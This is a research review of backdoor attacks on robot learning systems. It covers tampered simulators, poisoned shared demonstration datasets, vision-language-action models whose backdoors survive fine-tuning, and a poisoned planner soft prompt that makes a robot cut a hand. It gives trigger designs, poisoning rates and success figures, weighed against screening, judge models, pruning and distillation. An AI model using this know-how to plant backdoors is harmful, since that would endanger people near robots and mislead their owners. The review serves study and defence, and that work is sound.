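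Rathbun, Lin and colleagues then put the trained policies on real machines, with two Turtlebots at the junction and a Fetch robot as the waiter. They hung a plus shape cut from foam from the ceiling. Without the foam, the robots did their jobs. In one filmed run with the foam, one Turtlebot began to stop for the other, but when the foam came into view, it drove on and hit the other robot. The Fetch turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

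These were small demonstrations. The paper supports the videos with speed plots from two runs per robot and gives no success rate on hardware. The conditions were also favorable, because the researchers made the real rooms nearly identical to the simulated ones and surrounded them with flat walls to hide the background. The demonstrations show that a backdoor from a simulator can survive the move to a physical robot, but not how often it would.

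Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured attack success rates on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that steered using a camera and a laser distance sensor. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. TrojDRL succeeded in 34.5% of triggered trials and SleeperNets in 21.3%, far below their usual results in simulation. The researchers' own attack succeeded in 83.5%. Without the patch, the robot under that attack reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for an untampered policy.

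The attacker in these trials controls what the camera sees but not the laser readings, which differ on every run. A policy that has learned to respond to one exact combination of the two may not respond to another. Daze might succeed less often on a robot with several sensors for the same reason, though nobody seems to have tested this. The more successful attack adds training steps that push the policy towards the attacker's command. This appears to require control of the training program, which a simulator's publisher doesn't have.

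### A training partner that loses on purpose

Some robots have to learn among other moving agents. A developer may download a ready-made policy to control the other car or the opponent, and this policy can carry out the attack using only legal moves. Liu, Cullen and colleagues demonstrated this in two-player Atari games. The malicious opponent mostly plays to win, but occasionally it stands still for four steps, which is the trigger. If the learner happens to respond with the four actions the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the learner's fist.

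The learner really earns its points, and no one has changed any files or rewards. It learns that a certain response to a motionless opponent tends to lead to good results. Afterwards, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it.

| Game | Success, networks without memory | Success, networks with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 31–34% | 39–48% |
| Boxing | 34–35% | 87–91% |
| Surround | 53–67% | 83–84% |

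In these runs, the partner had a 3% chance of starting the trigger. The paper's headline figure of over 90% comes from the best of twelve combinations of game, network and training algorithm. Networks with memory are more vulnerable, probably because the reward arrives some time after the response that earned it. The worst-affected Boxing agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. An older attack, which lets the attacker write the victim's whole policy, succeeded 93.6% of the time in the same setting, compared with 91.3% for the attack through the partner.

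The attack noticeably lowers ordinary performance in some tasks. One Pong agent scored 18.9 after training without the attack, 15.3 at the 3% setting and 12.2 at 5%. In a simple pushing task with continuous movements, the trigger worked 78.0% of the time, but the learner's ordinary score dropped from −24.4 to −42.7. Liu, Cullen and colleagues call the attack stealthy because training curves vary anyway, which is fair for small losses but less convincing for these. They tested the partner attack only in games and simple simulations, not on a robot.

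The malicious partner also has to keep track of its score and switch between several modes of play, which an ordinary network file cannot easily do. Accepting only plain network files and running them with the developer's own code would make this version of the attack harder. Adding other opponents helps less, since the malicious one still planted its backdoor when the researchers trained victims against a varied group.

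### What an owner can check

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues tested no defences against Daze. They advise using a simulator whose code the owner can read, but admit that reading it is not infallible. Tampering can be hard to spot because developers also alter simulations for legitimate reasons. In domain randomisation, they vary lighting, friction and sensor noise, and sometimes disturb the robot's actions, so that the policy learns to cope with real-world conditions. An attacker could present the foam cross as one more random object and the periods of random movement as one more disturbance. A full simulator also has far more code to check than the model files in which nearly all of Briglia and colleagues' participants missed the backdoor.

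Daze has to check whether the policy's last action matched the target to determine whether to disturb the next ones. This check is worth looking for in the code because legitimate randomisation has little reason to include it.

An owner can also compare chosen actions with executed ones. For the robot at the junction, the owner's reward program already uses the robot's distance from its goal. If the simulator also reports the robot's full position and heading, the owner can use the equations of motion for a two-wheeled robot to calculate the wheel speeds that produced each movement. If the simulator replaces both speeds with random ones, the chance that both fall within 0.1 of the chosen speeds is at most 1%. Training lasted 2 million steps, 2.3% of which were random movement, so the log would contain about 46,000 replaced commands, nearly all of them clearly different from the chosen ones.

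It is harder to distinguish Daze's random spells from legitimate disturbances. Legitimate disturbances should occur regardless of what the policy has just done, whereas Daze's random spells occur after the policy fails to take the target action in response to the trigger, and become rarer as it learns to take that action. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues expect that a detection method could look for links between the trigger, the target action and the random spells, but think it will be difficult to avoid false alarms. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a method. The comparison would be even harder with a simulator that returns only camera images.

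A second, independent simulator can help, depending on how the owner uses it. Running the finished policy in it is nearly useless, because the trigger is absent and the policy behaves well. Continuing the training there may also do little, because the policy has little occasion to unlearn its response to the trigger when the trigger is absent. In a comparable test of their own attack, Liu, Cullen and colleagues trained a backdoored Surround agent for 128,000 more steps against normal opponents, and the trigger's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

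A new policy trained from scratch in the second simulator should not have the backdoor, provided that the two simulators do not share the tampered component. This roughly doubles the amount of training. If the first simulator was tampered with, the old training logs contain the trigger. At a trigger rate of 1%, a log of 2 million steps includes about 20,000 triggered observations. The owner could feed the logged observations to both policies and examine those on which they disagree most. This method is also untested, and two policies without backdoors will often disagree.

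*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) recommends isolating the training computers. This would hinder SleeperNets but not Daze, which the owner installs along with the simulator. Methods that clean a policy's inputs while it runs need clean data for comparison, which a tampered simulator can't be trusted to supply. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a run-time monitor that has the same problem, since it compares a policy's actions with statistics from clean runs. An owner would have to collect those runs on the real robot or in a simulator from another source.

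## Poisoned demonstrations in shared robot datasets

A tampered simulator endangers owners who train by trial and error, but vision-language-action models usually learn by behavioural cloning. This takes thousands of recorded demonstrations, more than most laboratories can make, so laboratories and hobbyists pool theirs. One pool is the community collection on LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) reports that the collection contains 481 datasets, with 22,900 recordings (called episodes) and 10.6 million video frames.

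### What a contributor can change

At each time step, an episode contains camera images *I*, the arm's joint readings *s*, an instruction *l* and the action *a* that the operator made the arm take. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, which means minimising the average of

−log π(*a* | *I*, *s*, *l*)

over all the time steps in the pool. The formula treats every recorded action as correct, so the model copies harmful actions as readily as useful ones.

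A contributor or a paid data supplier can alter any of the four items. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to the images, the joint readings or the instruction, and pairs it with a different action. A few poisoned episodes may be enough. Clean episodes don't contain the trigger, so none of them show the robot taking the correct action when it is present.

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* that many different movements can complete the same task, so a dataset contains no single correct action for reviewers to compare each demonstration with.

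It is unclear how carefully the large collections check contributions. Bühler and Schutera write that nothing guarantees the integrity of contributors, and Zhou and colleagues say that developers commonly train on web-scale data with little filtering. Neither team audited the acceptance procedures of LeRobot or Open X-Embodiment, another large pool. Checking that files are complete and correctly formatted would not help much, because a poisoned episode can pass both checks.

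### A box with a toxic label

In GoBA, an attack developed by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker can add demonstrations to a public dataset but knows nothing about the model later trained on it. The researchers tested it in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 demonstrations per task. In one task, the instruction is to pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket.

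Human operators made the poisoned demonstrations by steering the simulated arm while a box with a toxic-material label stood in the scene. They left the instruction unchanged but made the arm pick up the box and put it down on the right-hand side of the table. The images, joint readings and actions in such a recording are consistent with each other because the arm really made that movement, but they don't match the instruction.

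The researchers aimed for 10% poisoned data, which under the paper's rounding rule meant five poisoned demonstrations for each task's 50 clean ones. They then trained two openly available models, π0 and OpenVLA, on the mixture. When the box was in view, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of trials and OpenVLA in 58.4%, averaged over four groups of ten tasks. OpenVLA's rate was lower mostly because it handled the box poorly. In another 37% of trials it moved toward the box but failed to pick it up or put it in the right place, so the trigger diverted it in about 96% of trials.

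Without the box, the backdoored models had higher success rates than untampered models in seven of eight comparisons. The differences ranged from 0.3 percentage points lower to 5.2 points higher. A buyer who chose by clean performance would usually have picked the backdoored model, as with the traffic-sign networks in *BadNets*.

The attack's success rate fell from 84.9% with 10% of the data poisoned to 66.5% with 2%, which is one poisoned demonstration per task, and to 22.9% with 1%. At 1%, only half the tasks had a poisoned demonstration, and the trigger worked only on those. Someone who contributes poisoned recordings of a single task to a large pool may therefore corrupt only that task.

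Zhou and colleagues also varied the size of the trigger, a packet of cookies, in tests on OpenVLA. The attack succeeded about as often with a packet a thousandth of the original volume (52.0%) as with the full-size one (49.3%), provided that the packet was equally small in training. With one exception, models trained on one size did not respond properly to another. A tester who guessed that cookies were the trigger could therefore still miss the backdoor by using a packet of the wrong size.

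### Physical arms

GoBA's results all come from simulation, but other researchers have poisoned data for real arms. Bühler and Schutera recorded episodes of a cheap SO-101 arm moving a Lego brick onto a black square. They trained SmolVLA, a small open model, on 320 of these episodes plus three poisoned ones, in which the word "!Imperio" preceded the instruction and every action was the same fixed joint position. When the instruction included that word, the arm failed in all 90 trials and moved to the fixed position instead. With only one poisoned episode in the training data, the arm completed the task in 6.7% of trials with the word. Without the word, the success rate was about 50% whether or not the training data was poisoned.

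An unpoisoned model's success also fell, to 27.8%, when the instruction contained the strange word, so about half of the drop after one poisoned episode comes from the unfamiliar word rather than the poison. If an attacker needed the same 1% share of the whole LeRobot collection, they would have to add about 230 episodes. Nobody has tested the attack at that scale, though the episodes would be easy to make because the attack reuses existing recordings.

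Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the arm's starting pose as the trigger. Their attacker poisons the data and later sets the pose, perhaps as a maintenance technician who has good reason to move the joints. They trained five models for five tasks on an SO-101 arm, with 100 real recordings per task, 10% of them poisoned. From the triggered pose, the task failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model and task. Success without the trigger fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. The trigger isn't in the images, so defences that clean up images hardly affect it. Compressing the images to half quality left the attack success rate at 86% and made the robot worse at its intended tasks.

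These rates count any failure as a success for the attacker, and the results don't show how an untampered policy performs from the same odd pose. Some of the failures might therefore have happened without a backdoor, as failures did with Bühler and Schutera's strange word.

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with two commercial industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, and changed five episodes, a tenth of the data. Their triggers were ordinary workshop objects lying away from the task. With a trigger present, the arm dropped a screw or some solder wire while lifting it in eight to ten of ten runs, depending on the arm and task. Without one, it did the task correctly in eight to ten of ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample. Dropping a part is a movement the arm is allowed to make, so a monitor that checks only joint positions,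 speeds and forces would not detect it.

### The same test for several attacks

These rates are hard to compare because the models, tasks and shares of poisoned data all differ. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran three backdoor attacks on the same simulated LIBERO tasks, with three models and 4% poisoned data. One of the attacks, *BadVLA* (2025), assumes an attacker who controls the training as well as the data. Another, *TabVLA* (Xu and colleagues, 2025), makes the gripper open. The third, BackdoorVLA, which Li and colleagues designed, makes the robot carry out a whole task of the attacker's choice.

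| Attack and trigger | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, a red mug | The robot fails its task | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| TabVLA, a red dot in the image | The arm stays still | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% |
| BackdoorVLA, an object and a word | The robot completes the attacker's task | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

The tasks and models are the same, but the definitions of attack success differ, and BadVLA's is by far the easiest to meet. On LIBERO's longest tasks, SpatialVLA with the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed only 19% of its clean trials. BadVLA's definition would count the other 81% as successful attacks, even though those trials had no trigger. Li and colleagues acknowledge that failures may come from the model's own limits and call for better measures.

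The benchmark also includes tests of two of the attacks on a real Franka arm with π0-fast. TabVLA's success rate fell to 20%. BackdoorVLA reached 50%, close to its simulated result, while the robot succeeded in 60% of trials without the trigger. The benchmark does not cover GoBA or State Backdoor.

In simulation, BackdoorVLA succeeded in 66.7% of trials when the trigger was only a word, 46.2% when it was only an object and 58.4% when it was both. The higher success rate with words is somewhat helpful for people screening data, since instructions are much easier to search than video.

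### Do the low-poison attacks hold up?

A smaller share of poisoned data leaves a reviewer less to find. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), which aims to control a robot's whole movement with 1% poisoned data, notes that adding more poison makes earlier attacks of this kind work better but often reduces clean performance. In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) report 93.2% attack success in simulation with less than 2% poisoned data, and 95.3% clean success. Their attack adds a small, smooth error to the arm's movement. Many models choose a batch of actions at a time and don't take in new observations until the batch is finished, so an error of 1 mm per action grows to 5 cm over 50 actions, enough to miss a cup.

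Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, reproduced four attacks on SmolVLA. They used two LeRobot datasets from SO-100 arms, one of sorting coloured cubes and one of putting a Lego brick in a box. They poisoned 20% of the data for State Backdoor and BadVLA, and 2% for TabVLA and SilentDrift, the rate specified in the papers on those two attacks.

| Attack | Poisoned data | Triggered frames with the attacker's action, sorting / pick and place | Clean frames with the attacker's action, sorting / pick and place |
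|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 20% | 86% / 74% | 1% / 1% |
| BadVLA | 20% | 38% / 82% | 0% / 0% |
| TabVLA | 2% | 38% / 73% | 14% / 44% |
| SilentDrift | 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With TabVLA, the model produced the attacker's action on 73% of triggered frames, but also on 44% of clean frames, so the trigger made only a modest difference. The clean-frame rate is probably high because the attacker's action is an open gripper, which is normal for much of a pick-and-place task. SilentDrift had no effect. Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that neither attack implanted a backdoor reliably at a 2% poisoning rate.

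The researchers tested the model offline on 100 frames it had not seen in training, and counted a success when the first action it predicted was close to the attacker's target. Errors can grow or shrink over a full run, so success on 86% of frames does not mean that 86% of runs would fail. Scoring only the first action may also understate the effect of SilentDrift, whose damage builds up over many actions. Nobody ran TabVLA or SilentDrift at a 20% poisoning rate, so it is unclear whether the attacks are weak or the rate was too low. The results are still a reason to doubt that an attack at a 2% rate will carry over to a new model and dataset, although GoBA worked in simulation with one poisoned demonstration per task.

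Syeda and Elmahallawy also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distribution of each model's actions on triggered inputs with its distribution on clean ones. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical, and they treated anything above 1 as suspicious. State Backdoor and BadVLA scored between 61 and 123, so the test easily detected both attacks. An owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot run this test directly, but could try likely triggers such as everyday objects and unusual starting poses. A high score would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that a backdoor works, since SilentDrift scored 54 and 32 despite never producing the attacker's action.

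### Screening the data before training

Zhou and colleagues measured how well a very simple screen works. Clean demonstrations of their soup task all end with the arm near the basket, so the screen discards any that end too far away. The published percentages fit a test with 47 clean demonstrations and 10 poisoned ones. (The paper's labels for its two error rates appear to be swapped, and the counts here follow from the accuracy figures.)

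| What the attacker changed | Distance limit | Poisoned ones found | Clean ones discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object goes | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 47 |
| Where the object goes | 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 47 |
| Only which object the arm picks up | 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 47 |
| Only which object the arm picks up | 0.05 | 6 of 10 | 20 of 47 |

Automatically grouping the end positions and discarding the smaller groups gave the same results as the 0.5 limit. The screen fails when the arm takes the wrong object to the right place. That attack works almost as well as changing both the object and the destination, succeeding in 60.1% of triggered trials compared with 62.3%. The test also favoured the screen, because every clean demonstration of a task had the same destination. Recordings pooled from hundreds of homes and laboratories do not share a single destination.

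Few detection rates have been published for other screens, but the way each attack alters the data suggests what might work. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes repeat one video frame and one action for 15 seconds, which a short program could find. A list of rare words in the instructions would also turn up "!Imperio", but would be less useful against "carefully", Li and colleagues' text trigger for TabVLA. When they also asked a language model to pick out suspicious instructions while the robot was running, BackdoorVLA's success on OpenVLA fell only from 75.4% to 54.7%, even though its trigger was the word "magic" between asterisks.

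Sudden movements are another warning sign. Xu, Shang and colleagues argue that standard checks on speed and acceleration easily flag attacks that jerk the arm or abruptly open the gripper, but miss a smooth drift. Comparing the recorded actions with the arm's measured movement might catch the drift. An error of 1 mm per action adds up to a 5 cm disagreement over 50 actions, which should stand out even if no single step does. The same comparison should catch State Backdoor, whose poisoned episodes pair altered joint readings and actions with unaltered video. Nobody seems to have measured how often the comparison would raise false alarms on low-cost arms with imprecise joints. It would miss GoBA's recordings, because the arm really moved as the file describes.

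A person watching the video would immediately notice GoBA, because the arm picks up a box when the instruction asks for soup. One reviewer could watch the whole LeRobot collection in about two and a half working weeks, since its 10.6 million frames last about 98 hours at 30 frames per second. But that reviewer would miss State Backdoor and SilentDrift, because the video in their poisoned episodes still shows the arm doing its job correctly.

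## Pretrained models that stay compromised after fine-tuning

A laboratory that downloads a pretrained vision-language-action model can rarely see the recordings used to train it. But the laboratory does the last round of training itself, fine-tuning the model on its own clean demonstrations, and a common hope is that this removes anything harmful the publisher put in. This hope is reasonable because networks often forget old skills when they learn new ones.

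### Why clean data may leave a backdoor alone

Training measures the model's error on an example and adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed. Take a neuron whose activation on input *x* is *h*(*x*), and let a weight *w* connect it to the total *z* of a later neuron. For an error *L* and a learning rate η, one step of training changes the weight by

Δ*w* = −η · *h*(*x*) · ∂*L*/∂*z*

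If the neuron responds only to the trigger, *h*(*x*) is zero for every clean example, so Δ*w* is zero too, however many clean examples the owner uses. Many training programs also shrink all weights at every step, but at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay rate of 0.01, both common values, a weight loses only about 1% of its size in 10,000 steps.

In real backdoors, the neurons that respond to a trigger usually respond weakly to other inputs too, and fine-tuning changes the layers around them, so a backdoor can fade even when nobody is trying to remove it. This is consistent with the traffic-sign network in *BadNets*, whose backdoor still lowered accuracy on images with the trigger after retraining on Swedish signs, though less than before.

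Fine-tuning also changes some parts of a model far more than others. A VLA has a vision part that turns images into internal features, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and a small action head that produces the movements. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an untampered model on several sets of clean tasks and compared it before and after. Weights in the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those in the action head and in the layer that reads the joint positions. Presumably the model can already recognize objects such as mugs, and a new task mostly requires new movements. Small changes to billions of weights can add up, so the researchers also measured how much each part's internal activity had changed, and combined the measures into one stability score.

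### A backdoor in the parts that hardly move

The INFUSE attack puts the backdoor only into the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes little. The attacker controls the base model until its release and has no access to the owner's data or training afterwards. The trigger is an everyday object such as a blue mug, and the attacker's demonstrations show the arm doing something other than the intended task when the mug is in view.

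The researchers planted the backdoor in OpenVLA and π0.5 using one collection of LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned both models on clean demonstrations of other LIBERO tasks, as an owner would. They fine-tuned SpatialVLA on Bridge, a dataset of real robot recordings, and tested it in another simulator, SimplerEnv. They also ran OpenVLA on a real Franka arm. The table gives average task success after clean fine-tuning.

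| Test | Untampered model | INFUSE, without / with trigger | INFUSE score | BadVLA, without / with trigger | BadVLA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% / 3.1% | 95.3% | 87.1% / 62.2% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% / 8.2% | 85.9% | 88.5% / 48.6% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% / 0.7% | 91.7% | 41.3% / 21.9% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% / 5.3% | 79.8% | 28.0% / 19.0% | 36.6% |

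The paper calls the score an attack success rate, but it isn't a share of trials. It multiplies the relative loss of task success when the trigger is present by the share of ordinary performance that the model keeps. On one set of LIBERO tasks, for example, the untampered model succeeded in 96.2% of trials with the mug in view and 96.9% without it, and the INFUSE model in 2.0% and 95.6%. The score is

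(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 96.6%

Any failure raises this score, so it doesn't show how often the arm made the movement the attacker had chosen. The 79.8% result on the real arm is also less alarming than it sounds, because the untampered model failed seven times in ten. With that many failures, an owner would struggle to notice the trigger and would have little use for the arm.

Zhou and colleagues show the scores before fine-tuning only in a graph, where INFUSE's scores stay high throughout and those of the older attacks drop sharply. But fine-tuning partly corrected the arm's path in an INFUSE example they plotted.

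The attack's score after fine-tuning depended mostly on which parts of OpenVLA held the backdoor. It was 42.2% when the researchers planted the backdoor in every part, and 10.8% when they planted it only in the parts that change most. An owner who trained the vision and language parts harder might therefore remove more of the backdoor, but would need more data and computing and could damage the general skills that made the model worth downloading. Zhou and colleagues suggest looking for parts that change unusually little during fine-tuning. That would be hard to use against INFUSE, because the attack picks parts that also change little in untampered models.

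### Two results for BadVLA that disagree

*BadVLA* describes a two-stage attack. The attacker first trains only the part of the model that turns images into features. This training keeps the features of clean images close to those of an untampered copy and pushes the features of images with the trigger far away. The cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

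The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model only on clean data, so the rest never learns how to handle the strange features. When the trigger appears, the arm starts moving normally, then drifts off course and fails. The attacker cannot choose what the arm does instead.

According to *BadVLA*, this backdoor survives fine-tuning well. The researchers planted it in a model trained on one of four sets of LIBERO tasks, then retrained the model on each of the other three, and did this for every starting set. Over the twelve combinations, the score averaged 93% and never fell below 71%. Zhou and colleagues got 31.7% on the same score and benchmark with a version of the same model, OpenVLA.

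The most likely explanation is that *BadVLA* kept the vision part frozen during retraining, as it does in the second stage of the attack. Zhou and colleagues' objection that the attack assumes some influence over the owner's fine-tuning is consistent with this explanation. Some owners freeze the vision part to save memory, and they would be more exposed than the 31.7% suggests.

Freezing may not fully explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning. In OpenVLA, the BadVLA backdoor sits in the layer that passes image features to the language model. Zhou and colleagues list that layer among those that hardly change during fine-tuning, so by their reasoning the backdoor should have survived. BadVLA may be more fragile because it works by disrupting the rest of the model, and fine-tuning changes how the rest responds, whereas INFUSE trains the vision and language parts to produce a specific response.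 Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Each team's result also favours its own attack, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than either figure.

The 1% poisoning attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* survived clean fine-tuning less completely than INFUSE did. Before any clean fine-tuning, the trigger sent the arm where the attacker wanted in 86.4% of 500 runs, and the arm's success rate without the trigger was 95.2%. These figures fell to 77.4% and 94.6% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, and to 73.4% and 90.2% after 5,000 steps. Part of the 13-point drop in the attack's success probably came from the arm becoming less capable overall, since its ordinary performance also fell by five points.

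### A planner that cuts the hand

Some robots use a language model only to plan, turning a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps, and leave the movements to ordinary software. The large model typically runs on a central server, and a company adapts it to kitchens or warehouses with a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers placed in front of every request. The soft prompt in *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) would contain about 262,000 numbers for a model the size of Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion.

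Their attacker is a contractor who trains the soft prompt or supplies the data for it. The language model on the server stays clean, so an owner could check it as carefully as possible and find nothing. Press accounts in Popular Science and Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* imprecisely describe the language model itself as compromised. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Gadget that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may rely on outsiders with the expertise or the computers to do it.

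A team at Binghamton University trained soft prompts for seven language models on 5,000 household tasks from the VirtualHome simulator. They also made poisoned copies of 10% of the data for each trigger word. The plan the attacker wanted was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. When a request contained a trigger word, the models scored between 97.3% and 100%.

The score gives partial credit, so a plan that picks up the knife but never cuts the hand still gets two thirds of the points. Even if every lost point came from a missing last step, about 92% of the lowest-scoring planner's plans would include the cut. Harmful steps almost never appeared without a trigger word.

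Averaged over six simulated tasks, the ordinary plans of the five backdoored models tested also succeeded 2 to 7 percentage points more often than those of planners trained on clean data. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. With one model, success at petting the cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, and with another, success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. As with the traffic signs in *BadNets*, a buyer would need an untampered planner for comparison to notice these changes.

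The researchers then ran a compromised planner on a robot arm mounted on a Segway base. They gave it toy fruit, a toy knife and a plastic model hand, and asked it to "serve apple herical", where "herical" is the trigger. The robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the plastic hand. The version told to the press gives the trigger as "CF". This was a demonstration, and they reported no success rate on hardware.

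Buyers may be able to test for such a backdoor easily by adding random words to requests. In one of the paper's side experiments, a planner with ten arbitrarily chosen trigger words also produced the harmful plan in response to unrelated words up to 71.6% of the time. Choosing the triggers by optimisation cut this to 2.5%. If the 2.5% rate held for any word a tester tried, adding a random word to each of 200 requests would expose the backdoor with a probability of 1 − 0.975²⁰⁰, or over 99%. The paper gives no such rate for planners with only two triggers, which may respond to unrelated words less often.

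Al Nahian and colleagues did not test any way of removing the backdoor. They doubt that pruning would help, because a soft prompt is so small that pruning it might ruin the planner's normal performance. But the server's model is clean, so an owner can discard the soft prompt and train a new one with a single graphics card and a few thousand trustworthy examples. If the contractor's dataset was poisoned, retraining on it would restore the backdoor.

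### Checking the plan before the robot moves

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, proposes using a second, trusted language model as a judge. The judge goes through a plan one step at a time and keeps a record of where the relevant objects are. This should help it detect harm that is spread over several steps. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put somebody's medicine in it earlier.

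To test the idea, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into copies of them, sometimes with five or more harmless steps between the harmful ones. They compared the step-by-step method with showing the judge the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Whole plan: harmful plans caught | Whole plan: share of alarms that were false | Step by step: harmful plans caught | Step by step: share of alarms that were false |
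|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 9.8% | 92.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 3.7% | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 7.1% | 94.6% | 31.1% |

For these three judges, the more elaborate method of checking one step at a time caught no more harmful plans and raised far more false alarms. It made them oversensitive, so they flagged the robot for walking towards a rubbish bin or turning on one light after switching off another. Step-by-step checking did help three weaker judges, which caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans when shown the whole plan. All six are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current judge would probably do better.

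The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless plans that the judge rejects, which differs from the share of alarms that are false. If half the plans in the test were harmful, GPT-OSS-120B would reject about 3% of harmless plans when it reads each plan whole and 28% when it reads step by step. Even at 3%, a kitchen robot that makes 100 harmless plans a day would stop unnecessarily about three times a day, and its owner might well switch the judge off before a trigger word came up.

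The test also doesn't directly show how well the judge would stop the attack on the planner. The researchers wrote the harmful behaviour themselves instead of taking it from a backdoored planner, and none of their six categories of harm covers cutting a person. Still, "cut hand" should be one of the easier steps to catch. This kind of judge needs a plan written as named steps, so it can't check a VLA that outputs only movements.

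### Backdoors outside the fine-tuned part

In a robot assembled from separate models, fine-tuning may never touch the compromised component. *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, TrojanRobot, on a robot in which a language model plans, a vision model locates objects and motion software moves the arm. The company that assembles these parts inserts an extra model between the planner and the vision model. When a trigger object is in view, the extra model changes the object names sent to the vision model, which then correctly locates the wrong object, and the arm picks it up.

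The researchers tested this on 18 tasks with four vision models, in simulators and on two kinds of real arm. An owner could fine-tune the planner and the vision model indefinitely without affecting the backdoor, because it is in a separate, extra component. Anyone who has a complete list of components and knows what each is for could easily remove it. In one version, the extra component is an ordinary vision-language model whose bad behaviour comes entirely from written instructions, which an owner with access could read.

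*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that does nothing until the buyer adapts the model. The attack targets image classifiers that buyers customise by prompt learning. The buyer leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every image, which steers the network towards a new task. The attacker imitates this step in advance and trains the network to respond to the trigger only when such a border is present.

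After the buyer adapted one of the networks, ResNet50, to a set of everyday photographs, the trigger worked 98.66% of the time. Without the border, the attack succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same as for an untampered network and no more than chance with 1,000 categories. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that two well-known detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models clean.

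The delivered network shows some signs of tampering. ResNet50's accuracy on its original task was 72.0% instead of 76.2%, a drop that a buyer could detect by checking the published figure. After adaptation, its accuracy on the new task was 91.0%, compared with 51.6% for an untampered network, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. Buyers are unlikely to complain about higher accuracy. The attacker also has to predict the buyer's task fairly well. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with photographs of faces, the trigger still worked 79.3% of the time, but accuracy on the ten everyday categories was 11.5%, barely better than chance.

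BadBone studies image classifiers adapted by prompt learning, which changes no weights, so it is not evidence about fine-tuning or robot arms. It does show that a test on delivery can miss the adapted model that people will actually use. A robot owner should repeat the tests after adaptation, using candidate triggers as well as ordinary tasks.

### What has removed a backdoor from a robot model

Clean fine-tuning has worked against weaker attacks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on OpenVLA, a backdoor from simple data poisoning scored only 7.8% after clean fine-tuning, and clean success was 92.9%, about 3.5 points below the untampered model. The backdoor may have been weak before fine-tuning, since similar poisoning produced no working backdoor in *BadVLA*.

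Pruning sounds more promising because it can target the neurons that clean training leaves alone, but no published result seems to show the usual procedure, fine-pruning, working on a VLA. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes the steps: the owner ranks neurons by their average activation on clean data, deletes as many of the least active as possible without lowering ordinary performance by more than a set amount, and fine-tunes the rest. On BadBone's classifiers, a pruning method called CLP suppressed the backdoor, but Help Net Security reports that it left the models too degraded to rely on. Zhou and colleagues tried a related measure against INFUSE, resetting up to 20% of the model's modules. The attack score fell from 95.3% to 90.4%, and clean success fell from 95.0% to 93.2%.

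Distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs, can change the right weights more directly. In *TMT* (2026), the backdoored model is the teacher. The owner records the action this teacher chooses for a clean observation, then trains a copy of the model to choose the same action for that observation, with or without the trigger added.

The training data now contains the trigger, so *h*(*x*) is no longer zero and fine-tuning can change the weights behind the triggered behavior. However, the owner must already know the trigger or have a detector that catches the robot responding to it, and by then most of the hard work is done.

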